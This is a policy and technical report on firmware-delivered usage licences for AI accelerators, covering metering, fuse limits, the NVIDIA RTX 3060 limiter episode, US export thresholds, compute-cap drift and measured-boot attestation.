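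Public vulnerability counts are rising because security researchers are finding more flaws with AI tools and normally report them. A chip's owner can use the same tools to search a governance feature's firmware, and a flaw found that way might never appear in the counts.

On the other hand, more vulnerabilities make it riskier to refuse updates. If a maker's releases are cumulative, as Intel's microcode patches generally are, an owner can't take this month's security fixes without also taking last month's correction to the networking limit. A cloud company that rents its accelerators to strangers could hardly go without those fixes for long, but an owner who runs the chips in a closed building with no outside users or internet connection could do so for years. Bundling therefore puts little pressure on the most determined owners, and for them a regulator would need a chip that stops working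 without the update.

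## A usage licence delivered by firmware update

A chip that needs regular permission to run gives its owner a reason to install updates they would rather avoid. The most detailed proposal for building such a chip from existing hardware is Petrie's, published in April 2024. The design needs no new circuits, so a chipmaker could send it as a firmware update to accelerators it has already sold.

Petrie wrote the design to support US export controls and kept it as simple as he could. The firmware decides only whether a chip may run, not which jobs it may run. He wanted approved owners to notice the licensing as little as possible and a regulator to be able to move to a more secure version later without changing the approval process.

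### From licence to halt

Each licence is a small file that lists a number of clock cycles, the one chip that may use them, and a serial number. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. The regulator signs the file, and the chip checks the signature with a public key stored in its firmware.

The firmware handles licences as follows:

1. After secure boot, it looks in the chip's permanent memory for a stored licence.
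2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any the chip has used before, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. If no licence passes, the chip reports that it needs one and refuses to compute.
4. If a licence passes, the chip records the serial number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter falls as the chip runs. When it reaches 0, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

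The chip records the serial number before the work begins. If it waited until the allowance had run out, an owner could cut the power just before then and reuse the licence. Ideally the chip would store several licences, so that it could move to the next without interrupting a job.

### The memory problem

The design assumes that the chip already has firmware verification and rollback protection, which keep the licence check in place. It also needs secure non-volatile memory, which the owner can't easily alter, to hold the chip's identity and the record of used licences. Petrie infers that NVIDIA's H100 has all of these features, because rollback protection needs secure memory to store the minimum firmware version. NVIDIA's public documents do not state how much secure memory is left over.

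Ordinary flash memory would not be safe enough for the record of used licences, because an owner could copy its contents, use a licence, and then write the old contents back so that the licence appeared unused. A signature on the record wouldn't prevent this, because the old record has a valid signature too. Petrie therefore suggests recording licences in unused fuses and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of bits to spare.

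His example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. On a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second (1.7 GHz), it would last:

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days

A chip that ran continuously for five years would need about 270 of these licences. Each one must burn at least one more fuse, so a chip with 100 spare bits could record at most 100 licences and would run out after about 22 months.

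Petrie proposes putting more cycles in each licence. With 100 spare bits, each licence would have to last at least 18 days to cover the five years, and with 50 bits at least 37 days. But the chip loses any unused allowance when the power goes off. If the operator restarts it once a month, it will use 60 licences in five years however large each one is, so 50 spare bits won't be enough.

A better counter would ease this problem. O'Gara and colleagues consider burning fuses practical only for rare events, such as activating a licence. To track use, they suggest saving a running count to protected flash memory, perhaps once an hour. An owner could defeat a simple version by cutting the power every 59 minutes, before the chip saved anything. The designer could prevent this by adding an hour to the recorded use at every start, or by fitting a capacitor with enough energy to save the count when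 the power fails. Saving the count could also let the chip keep its unused allowance through a restart. But the flash memory would need protection from the owner, which existing chips may not provide.

For chips with no suitable memory, Petrie falls back on the method his later hardwired blocks use, in which each licence must match a new random number from the chip. The chip then needs no record of old licences, and the owner can't collect licences in advance. But after a power cut, a data centre with 100,000 chips would need 100,000 new licences before it could fully resume work.

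### What to count, and what to switch off

Any licensing system needs licences, meters and what O'Gara and colleagues call throttling actions, which restrict the chip when it has no valid licence. Petrie chose a very simple meter, which counts clock cycles, and the most severe throttling action, which stops the chip completely.

Every AI chip can count clock cycles. The total roughly measures how long the chip has been running, so it is easy to write rules around, but it includes cycles when the arithmetic units are waiting for data as well as cycles when they are busy. Other meters could count uses of the arithmetic units, data moved to and from memory, energy consumed, or data exchanged with other accelerators. Metering exchanges between accelerators would identify large jobs spread over many chips, so a regulator could leave small jobs alone. Accelerators already have counters for many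 of these quantities, which engineers use to find faults and improve speed, but a licensing system would have to stop users from resetting them, as they can now.

Using more than one meter also makes tampering harder. If the cycle meter recorded one hour of work while the energy meter recorded enough energy for ten, the chip could detect that something was wrong. Petrie proposes that the chip then discard the rest of its allowance. A lawful owner with a faulty sensor would therefore lose up to a week of licensed use, plus whatever work the halt interrupted.

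A chip without a licence could also slow down instead of stopping, or lose only one function, such as fast memory transfers. Mistakes would then do less harm to lawful owners, but unlawful owners would still have useful chips. Someone with 10,000 chips slowed to a fifth of their speed could still do as much work as 2,000 unrestricted chips, at least on jobs that are easy to split across many chips.

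Because the meter and the throttling action are both in firmware, the regulator doesn't have to settle these questions before the chips are made. Petrie expects that a later update could replace his simple on-off control with finer ones. That flexibility matters because research on licensing AI hardware is "nascent", according to O'Gara and colleagues, who leave open what to measure and how much use each licence should allow.

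### A mistake with a valid signature

A maker can mistakenly sign a release that weakens the licence. Suppose version 12 introduces the licence, version 13 accidentally stops checking which chip a licence names, and version 14 restores the check. An owner running version 13 could use licences issued for one chip to run 10,000.

Any chip whose rollback counter is 13 or lower will still accept version 13, even if it now runs version 14. Petrie therefore wants makers to test every release thoroughly before publishing it, and owners to raise the counter when they install a fix.

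NVIDIA signed a mistake of this kind in 2021. Cryptocurrency miners were buying up its graphics cards, which they used to earn coins by making enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle. In February, NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the driver for the new RTX 3060 would detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the guessing rate by about half. NVIDIA wanted to keep the cards for gamers and launched a separate line of processors for miners on the same day. According to *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, the company said users could not remove the limit because of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and its firmware.

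NVIDIA itself removed much of the limit within three weeks of the card going on sale. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that the company gave developers and Windows testers a driver that lacked part of the limiting code. The cards accepted the driver because it had a valid NVIDIA signature. NVIDIA said it had included code meant for internal development by mistake and withdrew the driver, but people already had copies. The driver had no expiry date, so Smith expected that miners could keep using it indefinitely.

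The damage was smaller than it might have been because the driver ran on Windows, whereas industrial miners preferred Linux, and because some of the other checks still worked. But a card with no limit could earn around $5 a day in profit, enough to make people look for the file. By comparison, an AI accelerator rented out at $2 an hour would bring in $48 a day before costs.

Petrie thinks his licence would probably be simpler to build than the mining limiter, because the firmware would count all work the same way and would not have to recognise a particular kind. That would help against owners who disguise their workloads, but not against a maker that signed the wrong file.

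### How to make an unwilling owner update

An accelerator already in a data centre has no licence check, so nothing in it can force the owner to install the update that adds one. Petrie suggests that governments require the update by law if they can. Otherwise, manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty, or the US government could make it a condition of the favourable treatment some buyers receive under export rules. On new chips, the manufacturer would load the firmware and raise the rollback counter at the factory.

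Once the licence check is in place, it can enforce later updates. Petrie and Aarne propose that each licence specify a minimum firmware version. If the regulator wants every chip on version 14, it starts issuing licences that require version 14. An owner who stays on version 13 can use up the licences they already have, and then the chip stops. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can carry both the licence and the update into the building on a storage device.

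Firmware can also have its own expiry date. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a scheme for international agreements in which each release has a limited lifetime, tracked by a clock on the chip. If the owner hasn't installed a newer release by the end of that lifetime, the chip locks or falls back to a permanent, more restrictive baseline ruleset. The first releases might last only a month, so that the signers could correct early mistakes quickly. Lifetimes could grow as the firmware became more reliable, and shrink again if AI began to change too fast for the rules. The scheme also lets signers extend the life of an existing release, since a disagreement about the next one could otherwise shut down every chip.

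Both methods rely on the old firmware to enforce its own replacement, which limits the mistakes they can correct. If version 13 has a faulty networking limit, a licence that requires version 14 will force the owner to install the fix. But if a mistake lets version 13 run without a licence, the owner doesn't need a new one, so its minimum version has no effect. An expiry date would still stop that chip, unless the mistake had also disabled the expiry check. Using both methods would therefore protect against more kinds of mistake than using either alone.

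An expiry date would also have limited how long NVIDIA's faulty driver could be used, but only with a clock that the owner couldn't reset, as they easily can on an ordinary computer. O'Gara and colleagues want a secure clock to resist attempts to slow it by changing the temperature or interfering with its power supply. The clock would also need a battery or some other way to keep time while the chip was off, and adding one would take more than a firmware update.

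Without a secure clock, the chip can measure a licence only by use, and the owner can save licences for later. Suppose a regulator sends one 10¹⁵-cycle licence a week and the owner runs the chip only every other week. After a year, the owner has 26 unused licences, enough for almost six months of continuous operation. Those licences also carry last year's minimum version, so the owner could ignore a new rule for just as long. Petrie proposes requiring signed evidence from the chip that it has used its old licences before the regulator issues more. With a secure clock, the regulator could put a final activation date on each licence.

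Voluntary updates are enough if a chip only has to prove which rules it followed, because its report can include the firmware version it was running. But they can't ensure that everyone follows the new rules. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly delays an update until its rivals have installed theirs, and is then the only one still able to break the new rule.

### How often to renew

A regulator can enforce a new rule faster by issuing shorter licences. In Petrie and Aarne's example, a chip needs a licence every three months, so its owner could ignore an update for that long. The table shows the calculation for chips that run continuously and hold one licence at a time.

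| Length of licence | Longest delay before a new rule applies | Licences per chip over five years | Licences per year for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | About 1,830 | 36.5 million |
| 6.8 days (10¹⁵ cycles at 1.7 GHz) | 6.8 days | About 270 | 5.4 million |
| 30 days | 30 days | About 60 | 1.2 million |
| 90 days | 90 days | About 20 | 0.4 million |

Signing this many files would not be difficult, since even 5.4 million licences a year is only about one every six seconds. However, a chip that records licences in 100 spare fuses would have enough fuses for the full five years only with 30-day or 90-day licences.

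The people who approve and deliver licences bear the greater burden. Petrie would have the regulator approve and sign licences and the chipmaker distribute them from its existing servers. He would not let the chipmaker decide, because a company might approve a customer to avoid bad publicity from refusing. The regulator could save everyone work by approving an owner once and issuing a batch of licences. But this would lengthen the delay before new rules take effect, since an owner who holds four weekly licences can ignore a new rule for about four weeks.

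Lawful owners would want those spare licences in case the regulator's service failed. A two-day interruption would stop every chip that relied on a single daily licence, while an owner with four weekly licences could keep working through an interruption of three weeks or more. A regulator can't give lawful owners this protection without giving unwilling owners the same amount of time, unless it can tell them apart in advance.

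Some data centres keep their AI systems off the internet to protect them from theft, which makes it harder to deliver licences frequently. Petrie and Aarne suggest using a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. Licences could then enter the building automatically with no risk of secrets leaving by the same path. The diode would work with chips that keep a record of used serial numbers, but not with chips that send out a new random number for each licence. Any usage reports required by the regulator would also need a separate way out.

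Firmware that expires needs to stay valid for longer than a licence does, because installing it takes more work. Even Meta's faster update system took nearly four weeks to reach 90% of the company's own network cards. If an accelerator fleet updated at that pace and each release expired after a month, close to 10% of the chips could lock even though their owner was trying to comply. The signers could avoid much of this by publishing each release well before the previous one expired.

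### Intel's licensed processor features

O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand as a licensing system that a chipmaker has already used commercially. Intel sold some of its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors with certain functions switched off, including circuits that speed up encryption and data movement. Customers could pay once to activate a function or pay according to use. They loaded a signed activation file into the processor's permanent memory, and the processor checked the file and turned the function on after a full restart.

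The pay-per-use version had much of what Petrie's design needs. Intel (2022) documents a meter of the processor's powered-on time that only counts up, along with separate counters for the licensed functions. The main counter has 32 bits and normally counts in seconds, so it would take 136 years to overflow. The processor could also sign hashes of its licence and meter records so that others could check them remotely. A chip with this kind of memory would not have to ration licences to save fuses.

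An Intel processor without a licence still worked as an ordinary processor, so a faulty activation deprived the customer of only one extra function, whereas a faulty usage licence could stop an entire accelerator. Intel's customers also had less to gain from breaking the system than a company or state that wanted to train a forbidden model. Intel On Demand is therefore good evidence that a chipmaker can build licences and meters into a commercial product, but it provides little evidence of how well they would resist a determined owner.

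Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that many customers objected to paying extra for circuits already in the processors they had bought. Intel archived the programme's public code repository in November 2025, and TechSpot called the programme "effectively dead". An earlier Intel scheme had sold codes that unlocked extra cache memory and the Hyper-Threading feature on a single processor model. According to TechRadar, that scheme met a hostile reception and Intel soon dropped it.

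A government could issue usage licences free of charge, which would remove the complaint about paying twice, but buyers would still have to accept a chip that can stop working. Petrie answers that makers could sell licensed chips to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. Those customers might well prefer a restricted chip to none, but the argument does not apply to buyers who can already get unrestricted ones.

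### A year to deploy, and what could go wrong

Petrie estimated that developers could produce a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that chips could have the licence within a year. He expected a more secure hardware version to take two to four years. He acknowledged that these figures are rough because the details of accelerator designs are not public.

Nobody has tested the estimate. In December 2025, 20 months after Petrie's paper appeared, NVIDIA was still saying its GPUs contained no kill switches. No government had required the feature and NVIDIA opposed it, so its absence doesn't mean the engineering was harder than Petrie thought.

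The paper's list of weaknesses is a better reason for caution. Petrie gives reasonably specific defences against copied, reused and forged licences, because these depend on signatures, identities and records that he can describe without knowing the chip's internal layout. He is less specific about how to stop an owner from tampering with the meter, using the chip in a way that avoids the checks, or disabling the halt. Tying the checks to operations the chip must perform often would make them harder to avoid, but he says only that the defences for the halt will depend on how the maker builds it. A licence does little if the chip keeps running after the meter reaches 0, so six months might be enough time to write the firmware but not to make it secure.

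Stolen keys are another weakness, as they are for hardwired licences. Here the chipmaker's key must be protected as well as the regulator's, because a thief could use it to sign firmware that doesn't check for a licence. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, which would protect against the theft of one regulator's key but not of the chipmaker's.

Petrie also accepts that the firmware would remain open to physical attack, though he thinks such attacks might be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. A software-only attack would be far more serious, because the owner could easily apply it to every chip.

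He therefore wants outside experts to review and attack the design before anyone relies on it, since a chipmaker may care more about keeping costs low and not disturbing customers. He also proposes rewards for people who privately report flaws, funded by chipmakers if the law allows it, and unannounced inspections for missing or altered chips. The regulator could reuse the licence format for later hardware versions, so the work of setting up approvals would not be wasted if the firmware proved temporary.

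## Fixed numeric limits and rules that change

A regulator that issues usage licences can change their terms at each renewal, but a numeric limit fixed in silicon has to remain suitable for as long as the chip is in use. Governments' rules for AI hardware already contain many numeric limits, and the United States has revised its own repeatedly since 2022.

### What it takes to fix a number

The speed of the links between chips is the easiest quantity to cap. NVIDIA's A100 accelerator has twelve links that each carry 50 gigabytes per second (GB/s), or 600 GB/s in total. If the factory permanently switches off four of them, the total cannot exceed 400 GB/s.

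Operations per second depend on how many arithmetic units a chip has and how fast its clock runs. The A100 has 108 blocks of these units. Each block can do 2,048 operations on 16-bit numbers in one clock cycle, and the clock runs at up to 1.41 billion cycles per second:

108 × 2,048 × 1.41 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second

Switching off five blocks would bring the chip below 3 × 10¹⁴. The designer would also have to cap the clock speed in hardware, or the owner could make up the loss by running the remaining blocks faster.

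A cap on the total operations used to train a model is much harder to build into a chip, because training is spread over thousands of chips and each one can count only its own share. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A job on 10,000 chips reaches the limit after 289 days, when each chip has done 10²² operations. A designer could give every chip a permanent lifetime allowance of 10²², but then any chip would stop after 289 days of continuous work, even if it had never been used for training. An owner with 20,000 chips could still train one model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the limit. Enforcing a cap on training therefore requires adding up the counts from all the chips in a job.

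### RAND's Fixed Set

The 2024 RAND report that Heim co-wrote proposed a networking limit called Fixed Set, which connects a small group of chips with fast links but allows only slow communication with chips outside the group. According to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the researchers were looking for technical features that could exempt chips from US export controls.

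To see why this would hinder training, suppose several sets of chips are training a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. After each step, every set has to share its corrections to those numbers, about 2 terabytes at 2 bytes each. This takes 5 seconds at 400 GB/s but 33 minutes at 1 GB/s. The slower speed hardly affects a set that only answers users' questions, because even 100,000 words of text per second is less than a megabyte.

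The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, has since put a minimal version of such a limit on real hardware, as described in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy paper, suggests selling chips in fixed sets to prevent unauthorised training. It also warns that some of the mechanisms it covers may need years of research before they are secure, and asks the government to phase in any requirement.

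The effect of a bandwidth limit depends on how developers train models. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, lets groups of chips train separately and share corrections about 500 times less often. Spread over 500 steps, the 33-minute exchange adds 4 seconds per step, less than the older method needs at 400 GB/s. The first tests used small language models, so the savings may be smaller for large ones. Aarne and Petrie think chips with a guarantee processor could probably detect and prevent distributed training, but that would require a rule about the chips' workload as well as a cap on link bandwidth.

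### US chip limits since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, sets export limits on AI chips. Its first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), applied to chips from 21 October that year. A chip needed a licence for China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more and had a performance score of at least 4,800. The score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits, so 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second give 4,800. The A100 met both conditions, with 600 GB/s and a score of 4,992.

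NVIDIA needed to get below only one of the two numbers. Its A800, made for China, lowered the link speed to 400 GB/s. According to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*, NVIDIA told Reuters that the chip met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". NVIDIA then made the H800, a similar version of the newer H100. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China* relays an estimate of around 300 GB/s for its links, though NVIDIA declined to say exactly how the two chips differed. The A800 and H800 performed almost as well as the originals in actual AI work, according to SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars*, and NVIDIA shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China.

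NVIDIA had a legal reason to make the limit permanent. The 2022 rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the restricted link speed, so it would still have covered a chip that an ordinary software setting could restore to 600 GB/s. The wording leaves unclear whether a chip counted as "programmable" if only NVIDIA could lift the limit, using signed firmware.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the bandwidth test, so a score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area. The bureau said this test was meant to pre-empt future workarounds. The new rules restricted the A800 and H800. The bureau had planned a 30-day delay, but Fortune (2023) reports that it told NVIDIA the restrictions applied immediately.

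The chips already in China kept their reduced link speed, which was no longer a criterion under the new rule, so an adjustable limit on link speed would not have helped. With an adjustable limit on arithmetic speed, an update could have brought the A800's score below 4,800 by slowing the chip by about 4%. The H800, with a score near 15,800, would have had to lose about 70% of its speed, and few owners would install that update willingly.

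The bureau expected to correct the 2022 rule. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it said it had issued the rule in interim form because some effects might be unintended, and it answered 43 public comments on 78 topics. Aarne and Petrie think the revised limits worked reasonably well because they covered the relevant chips and evasion shifted from legal redesigns to smuggling.

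| Date | Main numbers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Score of 4,800 and links of 600 GB/s | Licence needed for China if a chip met both |
| October 2023 | Score of 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 | Bandwidth test dropped |
| January 2026 | Score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Case-by-case review of exports to China and Macau |
| November 2026 | Combined score above 12,000,000 | Licence needed for chips in data centres that provide this much computing to certain foreign companies |

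In January 2025, between the second and third of these rules, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with different terms for different groups of countries. In April, the government began requiring a licence for NVIDIA's H20, a chip the company had designed to fit the 2023 limits. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

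The January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, didn't raise the 4,800 threshold. Chips above it still needed a licence, but the bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse one for the NVIDIA H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The rule introduced a limit on memory bandwidth, which the 2022 test did not include. It also capped each product's shipments to China and Macau at half of its US shipments, which a chip's circuits could not check. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes the official in charge, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

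A US tariff introduced the same month applies to chips within set ranges rather than to all chips above a limit. According to JD Supra, one range covers chips with scores between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s. A circuit that only checks for a maximum could not apply such a rule.

Judging by the list of changes in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the interim rule of 19 November 2026 added a threshold of 12,000,000 and left the existing chip thresholds unchanged. It also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The new threshold equals 2,500 chips that each score 4,800, or about 570 that score 21,000. It applies to computing power that a data centre, or several linked ones, provides to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to the law firm Wiley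 Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau had held since 2009 that remote access to computing power fell outside its export rules. A chip designed around the 2022 rule would have had no way to determine where a remote customer was headquartered.

### Thresholds for training compute

Legislators have also set compute thresholds for whole training runs. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Article 51(3) lets the European Commission amend the threshold, but Ansari notes that the article contains no formula for doing so.

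Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶, and review it regularly. The compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it would also grow tenfold in about 20 months, offsetting the increase in the threshold.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the higher figure, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold. California's law also requires a state agency to recommend each year, starting by 2027, whether to update the definition, but the legislature would have to make any change.

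All three laws use the threshold to decide who has to publish plans, assess risks or report incidents. If the threshold becomes too low, more companies have to do this work, but a chip that halted at the same outdated number would stop their training runs.

### How a fixed cap drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a cap of C operations, fixed at manufacture, admits after t years what once needed:

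C × gᵗ

For example, if efficiency doubles every year (g = 2), then after three years a developer limited to 10²⁵ operations can train a model that would originally have needed 8 × 10²⁵.

A widely used estimate of g comes from Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. The table applies their figures to a cap of 10²⁵ operations over five years.

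| Time for required compute to halve | g | Operations once needed for what the cap admits after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 | 2 × 10²⁶ (20 times the cap) |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ (181 times) |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 4.1 × 10²⁸ (4,096 times) |

The range is wide, and the true rate may now lie outside it. The estimate covers a period before AI systems did much AI research, so progress may have sped up since. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the gains appear only at large scale and that small models have improved much more slowly. A designer therefore can't confidently calculate what a cap chosen today will permit in five years, though even at the slowest rate in the table it would permit 20 times as much as it does today.

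Whether a regulator should lower or raise the cap depends on its goal. To keep a particular capability out of reach at the middle rate, it would have to lower the cap from 10²⁵ to about 5.5 × 10²² over five years. To keep up with the largest training runs, which double in size every six months, it would have to raise the cap to about 10²⁸ over the same period. The two caps differ by a factor of roughly 185,000.

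Aarne and Petrie favour letting the cap follow the frontier. They argue that better algorithms also help the developers with the most compute, so those developers should stay ahead and can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) uses an economic model for RAND to show that more actors have an incentive to acquire a capability as the cost of reproducing it falls, which is a reason to worry about weaker models too. The cap can rise if defences keep up with that growing group, but otherwise it has to fall, at least for the most harmful capabilities.

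Meanwhile, the same fixed cap becomes tighter for ordinary users whose work grows. If a user's needs start at 1/s of the cap and grow by a factor of w each year, the cap begins to bind after:

ln(s) ÷ ln(w) years

Suppose a hospital group uses one-tenth of the permitted operations to analyse scans. It will reach the cap in 3.3 years if its needs double every year, or in 6.8 years if they grow by 40% a year. In those 3.3 years, at the middle estimate of g, the cap's limit on a dangerous model loosens about 32-fold.

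Some proposed limits would become outdated in the same way, even though they are meant to leave ordinary use alone. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* suggests dividing data centres into groups of machines just large enough to answer questions with models up to a fixed size. One example is a model the size of Claude Fable, which the company estimates at 6 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that model needs 6 terabytes of memory, which takes about 43 H200 chips. If ordinary models doubled in size, lawful operators would need the limit raised unless developers compressed the models to fit.

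The US threshold score of 4,800 has already affected consumer products. After the bureau dropped the bandwidth test, the threshold applied to NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that scores about 5,300.

### Ways to keep a number current

A designer who can't predict the right number could choose a generous permanent ceiling, but it could stop only extreme uses. If the ceiling is 100 times what ordinary users need and their needs double every year, they won't reach it for 6.6 years. But compared with a ceiling set at ordinary needs, it immediately gives a dangerous developer what would otherwise take about 4.4 years of efficiency gains.

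Setting the number with fuses at packaging lets the maker choose it later. If designers instead fixed it in the circuits two years before the chip went on sale, then at the middle rate it would be out of date by a factor of 8 on the day of sale and by a factor of about 1,450 five years later. Fuses avoid the first factor of 8. They work well for rules about what a company may sell, because each new batch can follow the latest rule, but they can't update chips already sold.

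A limit can change after sale if the circuits hardwire a minimum and maximum and firmware signed by an accepted key sets the current value between them. Someone who steals the key then can't remove the limit or reduce it to zero. If the range runs from one-tenth of the starting value to ten times that value, the regulator can keep lowering the cap to hold a capability constant for about 2.2 years at the middle rate, or keep raising it to follow the frontier for about 20 months. A range wide enough to do either for five years would hardly be a limit, so the designer still has to decide in advance which way the number is likely to move.

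Owners can avoid a lower limit by refusing the firmware update, unless the chip also needs a licence or its firmware expires. Putting the limit in each licence avoids this problem. The licence in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* lists a clock-cycle allowance, and a regulator could add a field for the highest permitted link speed or cluster size. The chip would apply the new limit when it loaded its next licence. Licences could also set different limits for identical chips, such as those owned by a hospital and a frontier laboratory.

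According to Ansari, designers could enforce such values by adding logic to an accelerator's existing performance counters, so that the chip stops at a maximum set by the licence. But firmware can access those counters, so Ansari considers them the weakest form of metering against an owner who wants to cheat.

Limits in licences would also make stockpiling less useful, because a buyer who rushed to get chips before a rule changed would still face the new limit at the next licence renewal. Before the October 2023 rule took effect, NVIDIA was trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders early, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune cites. The bureau said it did not delay its 2022 rule by six months because a delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

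The table compares the methods by how far the cap drifts before anyone can change it, again with g at 2.8.

| Method | When the number can change | Drift before a change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in circuits two years before sale, at a tight or generous level | Never | About 1,450 times after five years of use |
| Fuse set at packaging | Once, before sale | 181 times after five years of use |
| Signed value within a fixed range, revised yearly | When the owner installs an update | 2.8 times |
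| Limit in a 90-day licence | At each renewal | 1.3 times |

None of these methods can apply a rule about something the chip doesn't measure. Between 2022 and 2026, the focus of the US rules moved from links to arithmetic, then to memory and the identity of remote customers. New firmware could combine readings from existing counters in a new way, which a circuit built for one comparison could not do. The regulator would have to rely on the data centre's records for the customer's identity.

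### A number nobody can change quietly

The best argument for a fixed number is that nobody can secretly loosen or tighten it. A government that controls an adjustable limit could relax it for a favoured company, or tighten it on chips in a country it has quarrelled with. US law already lets the bureau change export rules without prior notice or public comment, and the January 2026 rule took effect the day it was published. That rule was public, but a signed update or licence could change a chip's limit without anyone except the owner and the signer knowing.

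Inspectors can check a fixed numeric limit by opening a sample of chips, and the result remains true for as long as the chips exist. The January 2026 rule similarly requires an independent US laboratory to confirm the performance of each shipment before export, which it may do by testing a representative sample. If a firmware update could later double a chip's speed, the laboratory's result would be out of date as soon as someone installed the update.

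Buyers also have a commercial reason to want permanence. CNAS recommended in December 2024 that the Commerce Department define hardware features that would protect exported chips from new restrictions. A customer planning a data centre would value that promise more if the seller's government could not change the chips afterwards.

However, better algorithms make a permanent cap on training operations looser over time, by a factor of 181 in five years at the middle estimate. A rival state that accepted the cap because nobody could loosen it would therefore not get lasting protection. Other measures can also prevent secret changes, such as requiring approval from several parties and publishing every new value.

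The argument is much stronger for numbers that better algorithms do not affect. A chip could, for example, permanently reject any licence longer than 90 days. That limit would have the same effect in five years as on the day the chip was made.

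## Proving which firmware a chip is running

When firmware sets a chip's limit, an inspection of that limit is out of date as soon as the owner loads another version. A regulator therefore needs to know which version each chip is running. The same problem would arise with the guarantee processor described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), whose firmware could hold the ruleset.

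Regulators mostly have to trust what developers tell them. Ansari finds that compute rules in the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on figures that companies report themselves. For his firmware licence, Petrie wants each chip to attest that it has the new firmware and that its rollback counter has increased. If existing attestation reports leave out the counter, he would add a field for it.

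### Secure boot and measured boot

Many chips use both secure boot and measured boot. Secure boot blocks code that lacks an accepted signature. Measured boot records a hash of each piece of code as it loads, whether or not anyone has approved it.

With secure boot alone, a regulator has to assume that a chip is running the least restrictive signed version its rollback counter allows. Measured boot records a different hash for each version, so the regulator can tell which one is running. It wouldn't stop an owner from loading modified firmware, but the record would then contain a hash that matches no release.

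The chip keeps the record in a register that code can add to but can't set to a value of its choice. Each addition combines the old value with the new measurement:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two numbers end to end. Nobody can reverse the hash, so code that loads later can't remove an earlier measurement from the record.

An outsider also needs proof that the record came from the chip. The chip could sign it, but if every version of the firmware could use the same signing key, an edited version could sign a false record. Chip designers avoid this by making the key depend on the firmware's code.

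### A new key for every version

The usual method is the Device Identifier Composition Engine, or DICE, from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. It treats start-up as a stack of layers, each of which loads the next. The bottom layer normally sits in the boot ROM and has sole access to the device secret, a random number unique to the chip. When the chip resets, the bottom layer does the following:

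1. It computes the hash of the next layer's code, before that code runs.
2. It combines the device secret with this hash to produce a new secret.
3. It blocks all access to the device secret until the next reset and erases any copies from memory.
4. It starts the next layer and passes it the new secret.

Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) allows two ways to combine the numbers. The stronger one uses HMAC, a hash function that also takes a secret key. Nobody can compute its output without the key or work out the key from the output. If S₀ is the device secret, the first layer of measured code receives:

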